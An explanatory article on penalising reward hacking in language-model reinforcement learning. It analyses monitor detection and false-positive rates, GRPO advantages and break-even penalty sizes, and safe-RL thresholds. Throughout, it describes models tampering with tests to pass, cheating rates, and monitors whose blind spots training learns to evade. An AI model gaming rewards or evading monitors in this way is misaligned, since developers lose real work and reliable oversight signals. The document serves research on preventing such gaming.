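# Penalties against reward gaming: must they grow with what the gaming pays?

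## What is reward gaming, and what does a penalty do in training?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, often to improve their programming and mathematics. The score, or reward, is usually based on something easy to check that stands in for what the developers want. For example, a coding model may receive a reward when its program passes automated tests.

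Reward gaming, which most papers call reward hacking, means earning the training reward without doing what its designers meant it to measure. For example, a coding model can pass tests by tampering with them. A common remedy is to look for gaming during training and subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that shows it. How large the penalty must be, and whether it must grow with the reward gained by gaming, depend on how rewards change a model.

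Reward gaming is older than language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race. Rogero writes that simple algorithms found such behaviour more or less by accident, and that training then reinforced it because it scored well.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which captures what people want, with a proxy, which is what the training uses. The pair is hackable if two ways of behaving exist, π and π′, such that

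J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the average total reward. Switching from π to π′ then improves the score and worsens the result. Their example is a household robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and 1 in truth; cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and 2. With the coding model, tampering plays the part of π′ and an honest attempt the part of π.

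Skalse and colleagues' main theorem gives little hope of writing a reward that no system could game. If every possible randomised behaviour counts, a proxy is safe only when it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. They acknowledge that this standard is strict, because it rules out any proxy whose improvement could ever lower the true reward, and a given training run may never reach such a case. A reward with a penalty subtracted is still a proxy, so the theorem applies to it too.

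Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published rates for AI agents across 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of cases, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because only finished models were measured, we can't separate the effect of penalties from that of better tests or different training data. Gray Swan argues that the target should be very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that had 100 independent chances would have about a 55% probability of cheating at least once.

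### How training changes a model

Suppose the coding model is working on one problem. Its policy is the set of probabilities that it will write each possible answer. Training changes the policy by adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers that produce those probabilities.

An episode is one complete run, from the starting situation to the last reward. For language models, it is typically one prompt and one answer (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In longer tasks, where the model edits files and runs commands over many turns, a discount factor γ can reduce the weight of later rewards. A reward that arrives t steps later counts for γ^t of its value, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35%. Lambert notes that language-model training usually sets γ to 1, so later rewards are not discounted.

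At each training step the model writes several answers and a program scores them. The update then makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. The advantage, written A, is the amount by which an answer beat or missed the average for the current policy. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of these methods, gives the direction of the update as the average of

∇ log π(answer | prompt) × A.

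The first factor is the change in the weights that would make this answer more likely. The advantage scales that change and reverses it if the advantage is negative.

Several of the experiments on penalties use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO estimates the average from other answers to the same prompt. For answer i in a group with rewards r,

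Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The division puts easy and hard problems on a common scale; it also blunts very large penalties.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a coding task that provides realistic numbers. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems, and left a loophole that lets an answer redefine the function that runs the tests. The reward is 3.0 for passing the tests plus 0.5 for compiling. A real solution and successful tampering therefore both receive 3.5, while an honest program that compiles but fails receives 0.5. The model learned to tamper during ordinary training, without being prompted or fine-tuned to do so.

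The payoff from gaming, h, is the reward for a gamed answer before any penalty, which is 3.5 here. The honest reward, a, is the average reward for attempting the task properly, including failed attempts. Around the time tampering began to rise sharply, the model solved about 35% of the problems it tried to solve. If all the failed programs compiled, a was about 1.55, and the net gain from gaming, h − a, was about 1.95.

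Suppose a group of eight answers to one problem contains two that tamper, two that solve the problem, and four that try honestly and fail. The mean reward is 2.0 and the standard deviation 1.5, so all four passing answers have an advantage of +1 and the four failures −1. The update does not distinguish a real solution from a tampered one. But tampering always succeeded, while honest attempts succeeded only a third of the time and had an average advantage of −0.33, so the next version of the policy will tamper more.

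The speed of this depends on how common tampering already is. Let the model tamper with probability p and otherwise try honestly, so that its average reward is ph + (1 − p)a. If an adjustable number z inside the model sets p through the usual logistic curve, the slope of the average reward with respect to z is

p(1 − p)(h − a).

At p = 1% that is about 0.02, and at p = 50% it is about 0.49, which is about 25 times as steep. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these figures.) Gaming can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. Because of the same factor, a penalty that makes h − a negative pushes p down more and more weakly as p approaches zero, so tampering becomes rare but not impossible.

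### Monitors and penalties

To subtract a penalty, the training program needs a monitor that decides which answers gamed the reward. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark in which coding agents can hard-code the expected outputs or edit the test files. The paper compared three monitors: extra tests hidden from the agent, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model acting as judge. The judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the hidden tests added little. Wong and colleagues used both a judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text.

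A monitor's detection rate, q, is the share of gamed answers it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of honest answers it flags. If the monitor is a judge or a probe, it gives each answer a score, and it flags the answer if the score is above a threshold the developer picks. A lower threshold raises both rates. Wong and colleagues set their threshold so that f was 5% on a validation set.

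When most answers are honest, a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate can flag more honest answers than tampered ones. If 20 of 1,000 answers involve tampering, a monitor with q = 90% and f = 5% flags 18 tampered answers and 49 honest ones. The detection rate is hard to measure because that requires knowing about the gaming the monitor missed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tuning a monitor to reduce false positives and then testing it on cheating that people had identified by hand. Since the monitor could still miss cases, the institute treats its cheating figures as lower bounds.

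The group of eight shows what detection does to the update. Let the penalty be 3.0, enough to cancel the reward for passing.

| Answers in the group | Advantage, no penalty | Advantage, both tampered answers flagged | Advantage, one tampered answer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered, flagged | – | −0.58 | −0.77 |
| Tampered, not flagged | +1.00 | – | +1.29 |
| Honest, solved (2) | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.29 |
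| Honest, failed (4) | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.77 |

When the monitor flags both tampered answers, they earn no more than a failed attempt, and the real solutions get a larger advantage because their reward is now further above the group average. When it flags only one, the two tampered answers still have an average advantage of +0.26, against −0.09 for the honest ones, so the model still learns to tamper, but more slowly. Whether a penalty removes the incentive to tamper therefore depends on the detection rate as well as the size of the penalty. False positives cause a different harm. If the monitor had flagged both tampered answers and one real solution, that solution would have received the same negative advantage as the tampering.

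Because GRPO compares answers only within a group, a penalty affects training only if it lowers some answers' rewards more than others'. If all eight answers involve tampering and the monitor flags all eight, each loses 3.0, the mean falls by 3.0, and the penalty cancels out. The penalty can't push the model towards honesty on that problem until the model samples an honest answer.

A monitor's detection rate can also fall during training while the gaming continues, because the updates favour any style of tampering that the monitor tends to miss. This is called monitor evasion. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work once training began. Some developers use screening instead of penalties, leaving flagged answers out of the update.

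### Deterrence as a borrowed word

The training program applies a penalty after the model has written its answer, and changes the weights so that similar answers become less likely. The calculation above doesn't require the model to weigh a threat before acting, as a person deterred by criminal law does. The model need not know that a penalty exists, remember an earlier one or fear the next. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, and rewards still changed its behaviour.

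A penalty acts on behaviour the model samples in training, unlike a law, which a person can read and obey without ever having tried the offence. If a coding model has never deleted a test file during training, the penalty has never reduced its reward for doing so, and any reluctance to delete one must carry over from related behaviour or come from earlier training.

Still, the borrowed word partly fits the most capable models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that tests AI models, described systems that exploited scoring code while showing awareness that users did not want this. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* studied GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro playing noughts and crosses and chess against a computer opponent, and found preliminarily that the decision to cheat resembled a cost-benefit analysis. Expecting to be caught could directly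 influence such a model's choice, as it might a person's. Asking these models to behave has had little effect, though. In METR figures that Rogero reproduces, the rate of gaming was 80% with the original prompt and still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added. It was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

### Four ways a penalty can escalate

The simplest penalty is a fixed amount, P, subtracted from the reward of every flagged answer. People who propose an escalating penalty instead may mean any of four designs, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

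A payoff-scaled penalty equals a multiple m of the reward that the flagged answer collected. If tampering with the tests earned ten times as much on one problem as on another, the penalty would be ten times as large. Most training experiments can test the size of a penalty but not whether it must grow with the payoff, because every gamed answer in them earns the same reward. In the coding task of Wong and colleagues, tampering always earns 3.5, so a penalty equal to the reward and a fixed penalty of 3.5 would take the same amount from every tampered answer. They would differ only on honest answers flagged by mistake.

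A score-scaled penalty rises with the monitor's score. Papers often call it progressive or dense, which makes it easy to confuse with a payoff-scaled penalty. *hacktrace* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the reward R − λψ, where R is the ordinary reward, ψ is the monitor's score and λ sets the penalty's strength, at 10 in some runs and 2 in others. The penalty has no threshold, so honest answers are penalized too. At λ = 10, a score of 0.05 lowers the reward by half a point. The penalty doesn't necessarily grow with the payoff, because the monitor may give a high score to clumsy tampering that earns little reward and a low score to well-disguised tampering that earns the full reward.

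An adaptive penalty changes during training in response to gaming. Its weight may increase as gaming becomes more frequent, or it may expand to cover new flaws, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). There, a language model receives a list of the flaws already penalised, compares higher-scored with lower-scored answers from recent training, and names any new flaw that the reward seems to favour. It is told to prefer one or two precise entries to several generic ones, and it may return an empty list.

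A repeat-scaled penalty rises with the number of earlier violations, as prison sentences do for repeat offenders. It does not fit well with the way language models are usually trained. When each episode is one prompt and one answer, the model starts the next episode with no record of the last, and an earlier penalty affects it only through changes to its weights. Violations therefore have to be counted either within one long episode, where the model might tamper at several steps, or by the training program, where the model cannot see the count.

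## How large must a penalty be to make gaming unprofitable?

Consider one decision on one problem, where the coding model either tampers with the tests or makes an honest attempt. With a fixed penalty P, a tampered answer collects h and loses P with probability q, so it earns h − qP on average. An honest attempt collects a on average, but the monitor flags it by mistake with probability f, which leaves a − fP. Training makes tampering less common when

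h − qP < a − fP.

If q is greater than f, this is the same as

P > (h − a) / (q − f).

The penalty has to exceed the net gain from gaming, divided by the gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

The argument comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the field, add the possibility of court errors. If p is the chance of detection, and a court acquits a guilty suspect with probability ε_A and convicts an innocent one with probability ε_C, an offence is profitable only if the gain exceeds p(1 − ε_A − ε_C) times the fine. This is the condition above, with q = p(1 − ε_A) and f = pε_C. In this formula, a false conviction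 weakens deterrence as much as a false acquittal does, because people who may be fined even if they are innocent have less to lose by offending.

### The net gain and the monitor

The penalty only has to offset what gaming earns beyond honest work, so a high payoff doesn't by itself require a high penalty. In a second task from Wong and colleagues, for example, the model answers patients' medical questions, and each patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer that agrees with a physician's reference answer earns 1.0, while a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5.

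When the patient's suggestion is wrong, agreeing with it earns a reward of 0.5, while an honest answer earns 1.0 if it is right. If honest answers are right 25% of the time, which was the starting rate on the standard questions, agreeing earns 0.25 more on average. At 56%, the rate on an easier set, agreeing earns slightly less than answering honestly, even without a penalty. These figures assume that a wrong suggestion doesn't make the model less accurate. In Becker's account, better income from legal work similarly reduces crime by shrinking the net gain from it.

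The penalty needed to offset the net gain from gaming, h − a, depends on how well the monitor distinguishes gamed answers from honest ones. If the monitor makes no errors, the penalty has to be only slightly larger than h − a. If q − f is 0.5, the penalty must be twice as large, and if it is 0.1, ten times as large. When q equals f, the monitor flags gamed and honest answers equally often, so the penalty lowers both averages by the same amount and no value of P works. If the monitor flags honest answers more often than gamed ones, a larger penalty makes gaming more attractive.

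Statisticians call q − f the Youden index. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in programs that mark answers right or wrong, shows that when training compares answers within a group, as GRPO does, the learning signal is proportional to the checker's Youden index. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites theoretical work by Rad and colleagues in which checker errors change how long training takes but not where it ends, as long as the index is above zero.

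Penalties tolerate errors less well. The checker's errors in this theory weaken a signal that still points in the right direction, but a penalty has to outweigh a reward that favors gaming. A monitor only slightly better than chance will therefore fail unless the penalty is very large.

### The coding task in numbers

Wong and colleagues compared the two sides of the condition for their coding task. They set the penalty at 3.0, equal to the reward for passing the tests. To obtain a monitor whose errors followed no pattern, they took the true labels and flipped some of them at random. Flipping 10% gives q = 90% and f = 10%. Tampering then earns

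3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8,

and an honest attempt, with a solve rate of about 35%, earns

0.35 × 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25.

Both results match the published figures. The paper describes the false alarms as falling on correct attempts, but the figure of 1.25 requires them to fall on failed attempts too, as random flips would. If they fell only on correct attempts, the figure would be about 1.45. Honest work earns more reward than gaming in both cases.

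The break-even penalty in this case is 1.95 / 0.8, or about 2.44, so a penalty of 3.0 is slightly more than enough. That margin disappears quickly if the monitor's accuracy or the model's solve rate falls. The table shows the effect of varying them with the penalty fixed at 3.0.

| Solve rate | Monitor accuracy | Tampering earns | Honest attempt earns | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.44 |
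| 35% | 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 4.88 |
| 35% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | none |
| 20% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 70% | 1.40 | 0.20 | 6.00 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.00 | −0.40 | none |

At a solve rate of 35%, a penalty of 3.0 makes gaming unprofitable only if the monitor is more than 82.5% accurate, assuming its errors fall equally on gamed and honest answers. At a solve rate of 20%, gaming and honest answering have the same expected reward even with the 90% monitor.

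GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so the break-even penalty depends on the model's solve rate for that problem, and the average over the whole training set can mislead. On a problem the model never solves, an honest program that compiles earns 0.5, the net gain from tampering is 3.0, and the break-even penalty rises to 3.75. A penalty of 3.0 with a 90% monitor would discourage tampering on problems the model solves more than 20% of the time but leave it profitable on harder ones. Those harder problems are not rare, since Wong and colleagues give 20% as the average starting performance on their standard training problems.

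The same calculation can be done for real monitors. Before using their probe and four language-model judges in training, Wong and colleagues measured each monitor's detection and false-positive rates on labelled answers to coding problems. The last column below gives the result for each monitor, using these rates and the net gain of 1.95.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Difference | Break-even penalty |
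|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 0.12 | 16.0 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 | 4.7 |
| Probe, lenient threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 0.48 | 4.0 |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 67% | 4.2% | 0.63 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash judge | 84% | 11.1% | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 87% | 4.7% | 0.82 | 2.4 |

A penalty of 3.0 is well below what the standard probe would need to make gaming unprofitable, and just below what the Qwen judge, which the paper used for most of its experiments, would need. These figures describe the monitors before training began, and the break-even penalty would rise if the model learned to evade the monitors.

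The probe also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to the size of penalty needed. It was 67% accurate at the strict threshold and 70% at the lenient one, yet the break-even penalty is four times as high at the strict threshold. Accuracy depends on the mix of answers in the test set, so if most are honest, a monitor that rarely flags anything can be fairly accurate while missing most of the gaming.

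At the lenient threshold, with a penalty of 4.0 and a false-positive rate of 39.7%, an honest attempt earns slightly less than zero on average. It might still beat tampering, but the model could instead write a trivial program that compiles and fails, which earns 0.5 if the monitor never flags it. An honest attempt beats that only if 1.55 − fP is more than 0.5, so the penalty must stay below 1.05/f. For the 90% monitor, this limit is 10.5, far above the break-even penalty. For a 70% monitor, the limit is 3.5 but the break-even penalty is 4.88, so no fixed penalty would make honest attempts the best choice.

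Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar effect in law, where mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities. A few of Wong and colleagues' monitored runs collapsed into empty, trivial or garbled answers that avoided the penalty.

### Penalties that grow with the payoff

The fixed penalty needed to make gaming unprofitable grows with the payoff. If the monitor is 90% accurate and honest work still earns 1.55, each additional point from tampering raises the break-even penalty by 1.25. A payoff of 35, ten times that in the coding task, would require a penalty of about 41.8.

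A payoff-scaled penalty instead takes m times the reward that the flagged answer collected. Tampering then earns h − q × mh, or

h(1 − qm).

If m is at least 1/q, the part in brackets is zero or negative, and tampering earns nothing on average, however large the payoff is. The multiple has to be at least about 1.11 for a detection rate of 90%, about 1.43 for 70%, and 2 for 50%.

This only helps if honest work still earns something after false alarms. Suppose the monitor is equally likely to flag solved and failed attempts by mistake. Honest work then earns a(1 − fm), which is positive as long as m is less than 1/f. So whenever q is greater than f, any multiple from 1/q up to, but not including, 1/f works at every payoff. Above 1/f, a correct solution would score lower on average than a failed attempt, because it has more reward to lose, and training would favour failure.

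A developer who uses this rule doesn't need to know how much gaming pays or how often the model succeeds honestly. Both are hard to know in advance, and the success rate changes as the model improves. The developer still needs to know the detection rate, but a rough estimate is enough. With f = 10%, a multiple of 2 is large enough for any detection rate of 50% or more, and it leaves honest work with 1.24, about as much as the fixed penalty of 3.0 does. If the payoff is known, a multiple below 1/q can be enough. For the coding task with a 90% monitor, the smallest multiple that works is about 0.65, which deducts roughly 2.3 from a tampered answer.

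Many people's first instinct would be to set m = 1, so that a flagged answer simply forfeits its reward. Tampering still earns h(1 − q) under this rule, because the model keeps everything it collects when the monitor misses. Honest work earns a(1 − f), so tampering pays whenever

h > a(1 − f) / (1 − q).

With a 90% monitor and an honest reward of 1.55, that happens at any payoff above 13.95. The next table shows what tampering earns as the payoff rises, with honest work in the last row for comparison.

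| | Fixed penalty of 3.0 | Forfeiture (m = 1) | Multiple of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering, payoff 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.28 |
| Tampering, payoff 7 | 4.30 | 0.70 | −0.56 |
| Tampering, payoff 14 | 11.30 | 1.40 | −1.12 |
| Tampering, payoff 35 | 32.30 | 3.50 | −2.80 |
| Honest attempt | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.36 |

Forfeiture makes gaming unprofitable by a wide margin at the two lower payoffs, but at 14 gaming almost exactly breaks even. At 35, forfeiture would need a detection rate above 96%, and at 350, above 99.6%. A multiple of 1.2 works at every payoff because it takes slightly more from each caught answer than is needed to offset the gains from undetected ones.

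The multiplier 1/q has a long history in law. Polinsky and Shavell trace it to the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham and give the best fine as the harm divided by the probability of detection. They base the fine on the harm rather than the offender's gain so that people will still act when the benefit exceeds the harm. A developer usually has no reason to allow gaming, even when its benefit exceeds its harm, so the gain is a better basis for the penalty. Becker briefly considers a government that cares only about deterrence, which would also set the punishment above the gain. He objects that catching and punishing nearly everyone could cost more than the offences it prevents.

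Scaling the penalty also affects which kind of gaming earns the most reward. Polinsky and Shavell discuss marginal deterrence, which means punishing worse acts more heavily so that people who offend anyway do less harm. Their example is a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim. In the coding task, suppose the reward were proportional to the share of tests passed, a variant that Wong and colleagues also built. Gaming half of the tests would collect 2.0 and gaming all of them 3.5. With a monitor that catches 90% of gaming, a fixed penalty of 3.0 leaves an expected reward of −0.7 for gaming half and 0.8 for gaming all, so a model that games does better by gaming every test. A penalty of 1.2 times the reward collected leaves −0.16 and −0.28, so gaming half becomes the better option. These figures measure reward, though, and the gaming that earns the most reward need not be the most harmful.

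### When the payoff has a ceiling

A fixed penalty can do the same job as a scaled one if there is a limit to what gaming can earn. Call the largest possible payoff H and the smallest honest reward on any problem a_min. A fixed penalty greater than

(H − a_min) / (q − f)

makes gaming unprofitable on every problem, including those with the highest payoff. In the coding task no answer can collect more than 3.5. Even if some honest attempts collected nothing, a penalty above 4.38 would be enough with a 90% monitor.

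Ceilings like this are common. Many training tasks in mathematics and programming give the same reward for every answer that a checking program accepts, and none otherwise. In a third task from Wong and colleagues, writing short biographies, the reward varies between answers, but the score for detail stops rising at 15 factual claims and the total can't exceed 4.0. The reward for the simulated boat that circled for power-ups was closer to open-ended, because every extra lap collected more. The length of an episode would still limit the total, but perhaps at a level so high that a fixed penalty large enough to match it would be far too large for a single power-up.

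The two designs are equivalent in making gaming unprofitable, but they can treat honest answers very differently. With the 70% monitor, a fixed penalty of 3.5 and forfeiture of the whole reward both take 3.5 from a flagged answer that tampered successfully, so tampering earns 1.05 under either design. Under the fixed penalty, an honest attempt earns only 0.50, less than tampering, because a false alarm takes 3.5 even from a failed program that collected 0.5. Under forfeiture, that program loses only the 0.5 it collected, and an honest attempt earns about 1.09, slightly more than tampering.

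This difference could make an experiment misleading. If a payoff-scaled penalty did better in the coding task, where the payoff from gaming is constant, the reason would be that it penalized honest failures less. A fixed penalty applied only to flagged answers that passed the tests would have much the same advantage. At 3.5, it would leave an honest attempt with a reward of about 1.18. To test scaling itself, a developer would need to use problems where the payoff from gaming varies, and set the two penalties so that they reduce the reward for honest work equally.

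### Where the comparison with an offender breaks

A training penalty doesn't require the model to calculate at all, so it avoids an objection people sometimes make to Becker's theory, that offenders don't calculate carefully. Becker wrote that his approach doesn't assume perfect knowledge or very fast calculation.

Language models can also respond to threats in a prompt. In *Law in Silico* (2025), they played members of a simulated society. Simulated crime rates fell in all three scenarios when the prompt described heavier punishments, and reached zero when it described serious consequences as likely. No penalty had changed the models' weights, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how large a penalty a training run needs.

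A more important difference is how people and training programs respond to risk. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies criminology to reward gaming, notes that deterrence research finds the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. In Becker's theory, this pattern implies that offenders like risk. If they were indifferent to risk, only the probability of punishment multiplied by its size would matter, and a government could save money by catching very few people and punishing them very severely.

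The simplest training update is risk-neutral in this sense because it follows the average reward. If a developer runs the 90% monitor on only one answer in ten, chosen at random, the detection rate falls to 9% and the false-positive rate to 1%, so the break-even penalty rises from 2.44 to 24.4. In theory, the larger penalty exactly makes up for the missing checks.

With GRPO, a larger penalty may not make gaming unprofitable. Suppose one answer in a group of eight tampers and the other seven are honest failures that each receive a reward of 0.5. If the monitor misses the tampering, that answer has an advantage of about +2.65. If the monitor catches it and the penalty is greater than 3.0, the advantage is about −2.65, whether the penalty is 4 or 400, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. Leaving false alarms aside, the monitor must therefore catch tampering on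 this problem more than half the time for training to discourage it on average. A penalty of exactly 3.0 is worse because it brings a caught answer down to 0.5, the same reward as the failures. The update then does nothing to discourage tampering that is caught, while a missed answer still has the full positive advantage.

Certainty can therefore matter more than severity in training for reasons unrelated to risk preference, and false alarms are another such reason. For the 70% monitor, raising the penalty by a tenth also raises honest attempts' losses by a tenth, whereas raising the detection rate by a tenth leaves those losses unchanged. Starting from a penalty of 3.0, raising the penalty reduces tampering's lead over honesty from 0.75 to 0.63, while raising the detection rate reduces it to 0.54.

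The formulas also treat q and f as fixed averages, which suits random errors but not the errors of most real monitors. Suppose the model has two styles of tampering. The monitor catches one 98% of the time and the other 50% of the time, and the easily caught style is five times as common. The average detection rate is then 90%, and tampering earns 0.8 on average, as in the original example. But the style caught only half the time earns 2.0, well above the 1.25 for honest work, so training will make it more common. The penalty needed to discourage that style is 4.88, twice the figure calculated from the average detection rate.

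*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on faulty answer checkers, which often models mistakes as random even though a real checker tends to make the same mistakes on the same tasks. *Wrong the Same Way* tested how much this pattern matters. In one experiment, the checker for each of 64 problems accepted exactly one wrong answer, and the number of problems sharing the same wrong answer varied while the false-positive rate stayed constant. Gaming rose as more problems shared an answer, at every learning rate for which training settled down, and the effect vanished when each problem had its own copy of the model. An error that works on many problems is easier to learn than the same number of unrelated errors. A monitor's blind spots probably behave similarly, so a developer setting a penalty from the break-even formula should use the detection rate for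 the style of gaming that the monitor catches least often.

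## Is there always a finite penalty that is large enough?

The break-even formula covers a single decision that the monitor judges immediately. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and an early step can commit it to gaming that happens much later. Suppose the agent deletes the original tests at step 20. It can then finish only by writing easy tests, which the monitor flags when the agent submits its work at step 220. To deter the deletion, the penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent gains between those steps, even though discounting may reduce the penalty's value as measured at step 20.

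Research on safe reinforcement learning, mostly on training simulated robots to avoid crashes and falls, has established when a finite penalty is enough to prevent such failures. The results apply to reward gaming if gaming is treated as the failure. In nearly all of them the penalty is constant, and its required size depends on the payoff only through the largest reward that a failing course of action could bring.

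### A penalty that makes the best policy safe

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) separate situations in which a system can still avoid failure forever from those in which it will fail whatever it does next. The coding agent moves from the first kind to the second when it deletes the tests, although a monitor that checks only submissions would detect nothing yet. They proved that if the penalty for failing is above some finite level, the best policy never makes that move, and it earns as much as any policy that never fails could.

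The proof assumes that every action has a predictable result, that rewards have upper and lower limits, and that a system past the point of no return fails within some fixed time. The penalty must also apply to every failure and to nothing else. Larger penalties do no harm in this theory, because the best policy never incurs them. If there are false alarms, larger penalties can do harm, as they could for a single decision.

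One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses reward at a rate of 1 until it reaches the far end, but gains reward at a rate of 1 while falling off the near end, so without a penalty it may do better to fall. Crossing the shelf takes five units of time, and a reward one unit later counts for about 37% as much. If the fall lasts one unit, the lowest safe penalty under their formula is about 4.4. If the fall lasts five units, it is about 295, because the penalty counts for less than 1% of its full size when the robot steps off the edge.

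The penalty needed also depends on the rewards available on the way to failure. In another example, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. Any penalty above zero was enough when the satellite earned reward only for holding the right orbit. But the penalty had to be 111 when it earned a reward of 1 for being near the right height at any speed, including speeds at which it could no longer avoid failure. Reward gaming is closer to the second case, because gaming is itself a way of collecting the reward.

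A developer who would tolerate a small rate of gaming, say in 1% of answers, can't get that rate by choosing the right constant penalty, at least if training finds the best policy. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, the best policy within a risk limit takes the dangerous action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, it is best to take that action every time, and with one above 10, it is best never to take it. At exactly 10, every rate from 0 to 100% earns the same.

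The proof leaves open whether a finite penalty is still enough for neural networks, including language models. It relies on being able to lower the value of doomed situations without affecting the safe ones, but when a network learns about one situation, its estimates for others change too.

### The effect of delay

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simpler bound that shows how fast the threshold rises. Their example of a point of no return is a car going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. Once a violation happens, the system stays in that state and loses C at every later step. Let H be the largest possible number of steps between the point of no return and the violation, and let every ordinary reward lie between r_min and r_max. An unsafe choice then collects at most r_max for H steps and −C for ever after, while a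 safe choice can count on at least r_min for ever. With a discount factor of γ, the safe choice is always better if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

The table applies this to rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99. Since C is a penalty at every step, the fourth column divides it by 1 − γ to give the equivalent single penalty at the moment of the violation. The last column gives the single penalty needed by the same reasoning without discounting.

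| Delay H, in steps | Weight of a penalty after the delay | Threshold for C | Equivalent single penalty | Single penalty, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.11 | 10.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.7 | 173 | 100 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 151 | 15,120 | 500 |

The threshold grows linearly with the reward range, so if rewards ran from 0 to 10, every penalty in the table would be ten times as large. It grows exponentially with delay, because the weight of a penalty halves about every 69 steps. Lengthening the delay from 100 steps to 500 raises the threshold 87-fold, which is more than the effect of a tenfold rise in the largest payoff.

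In their own algorithm, Thomas and colleagues recalculate C during training from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. The penalty therefore depends on the rewards, but unlike a payoff-scaled penalty, it is the same for every violation at any given time, whether the violation earned a lot or a little.

Most language-model training doesn't discount, so the last column applies to it, though the gaming still has to be discovered before the training program updates the weights. When training does discount, Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one hopeless situation leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. For the coding agent, that means penalising it for deleting the tests at step 20. With γ = 0.99, a penalty at step 220 counts only 13% as much as the same penalty at step 20 when the agent decides whether to delete them.

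### Violations that happen only some of the time

Both of these results assume that a system past the point of no return is certain to fail. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) allows for chance. At each step, an AI agent either acts alone or asks for help, and at the same time a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. The agent and the human share one reward, which falls by c_ask when the agent asks, by c_over when the human oversees, and by λ when an unsafe action goes ahead.

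To get a finite threshold, they assume that any pair of policies that isn't perfectly safe leads to a violation with probability at least η. The best policies are then safe if

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η).

Unsafe behaviour could save at most the total cost of constant asking and overseeing, which is (c_ask + c_over) / (1 − γ). In the paper's test on a grid with patches of lava, each cost was 0.1 and γ was 0.99. The threshold is then 20 if a violation is certain, 2,000 if η is 1%, and 200,000 if η is 0.01%. The published proof gives a violation its full weight whenever it happens. If a violation could come as late as step T, discounting would reduce its weight to γ^T, and the threshold would be multiplied by 1/γ^T.

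A low violation rate calls for a larger penalty when the agent takes the unsafe action every time but a violation seldom follows, because the agent then gains every time and is seldom penalized. If the agent seldom takes the action, it also seldom gains from it, so the balance between gain and penalty stays the same and the penalty needn't be larger. The theorem doesn't distinguish these cases, so its threshold is often higher than necessary. A monitor that misses most gaming is an example of the first case, which is why the detection rate appears in the denominator of the one-decision formula.

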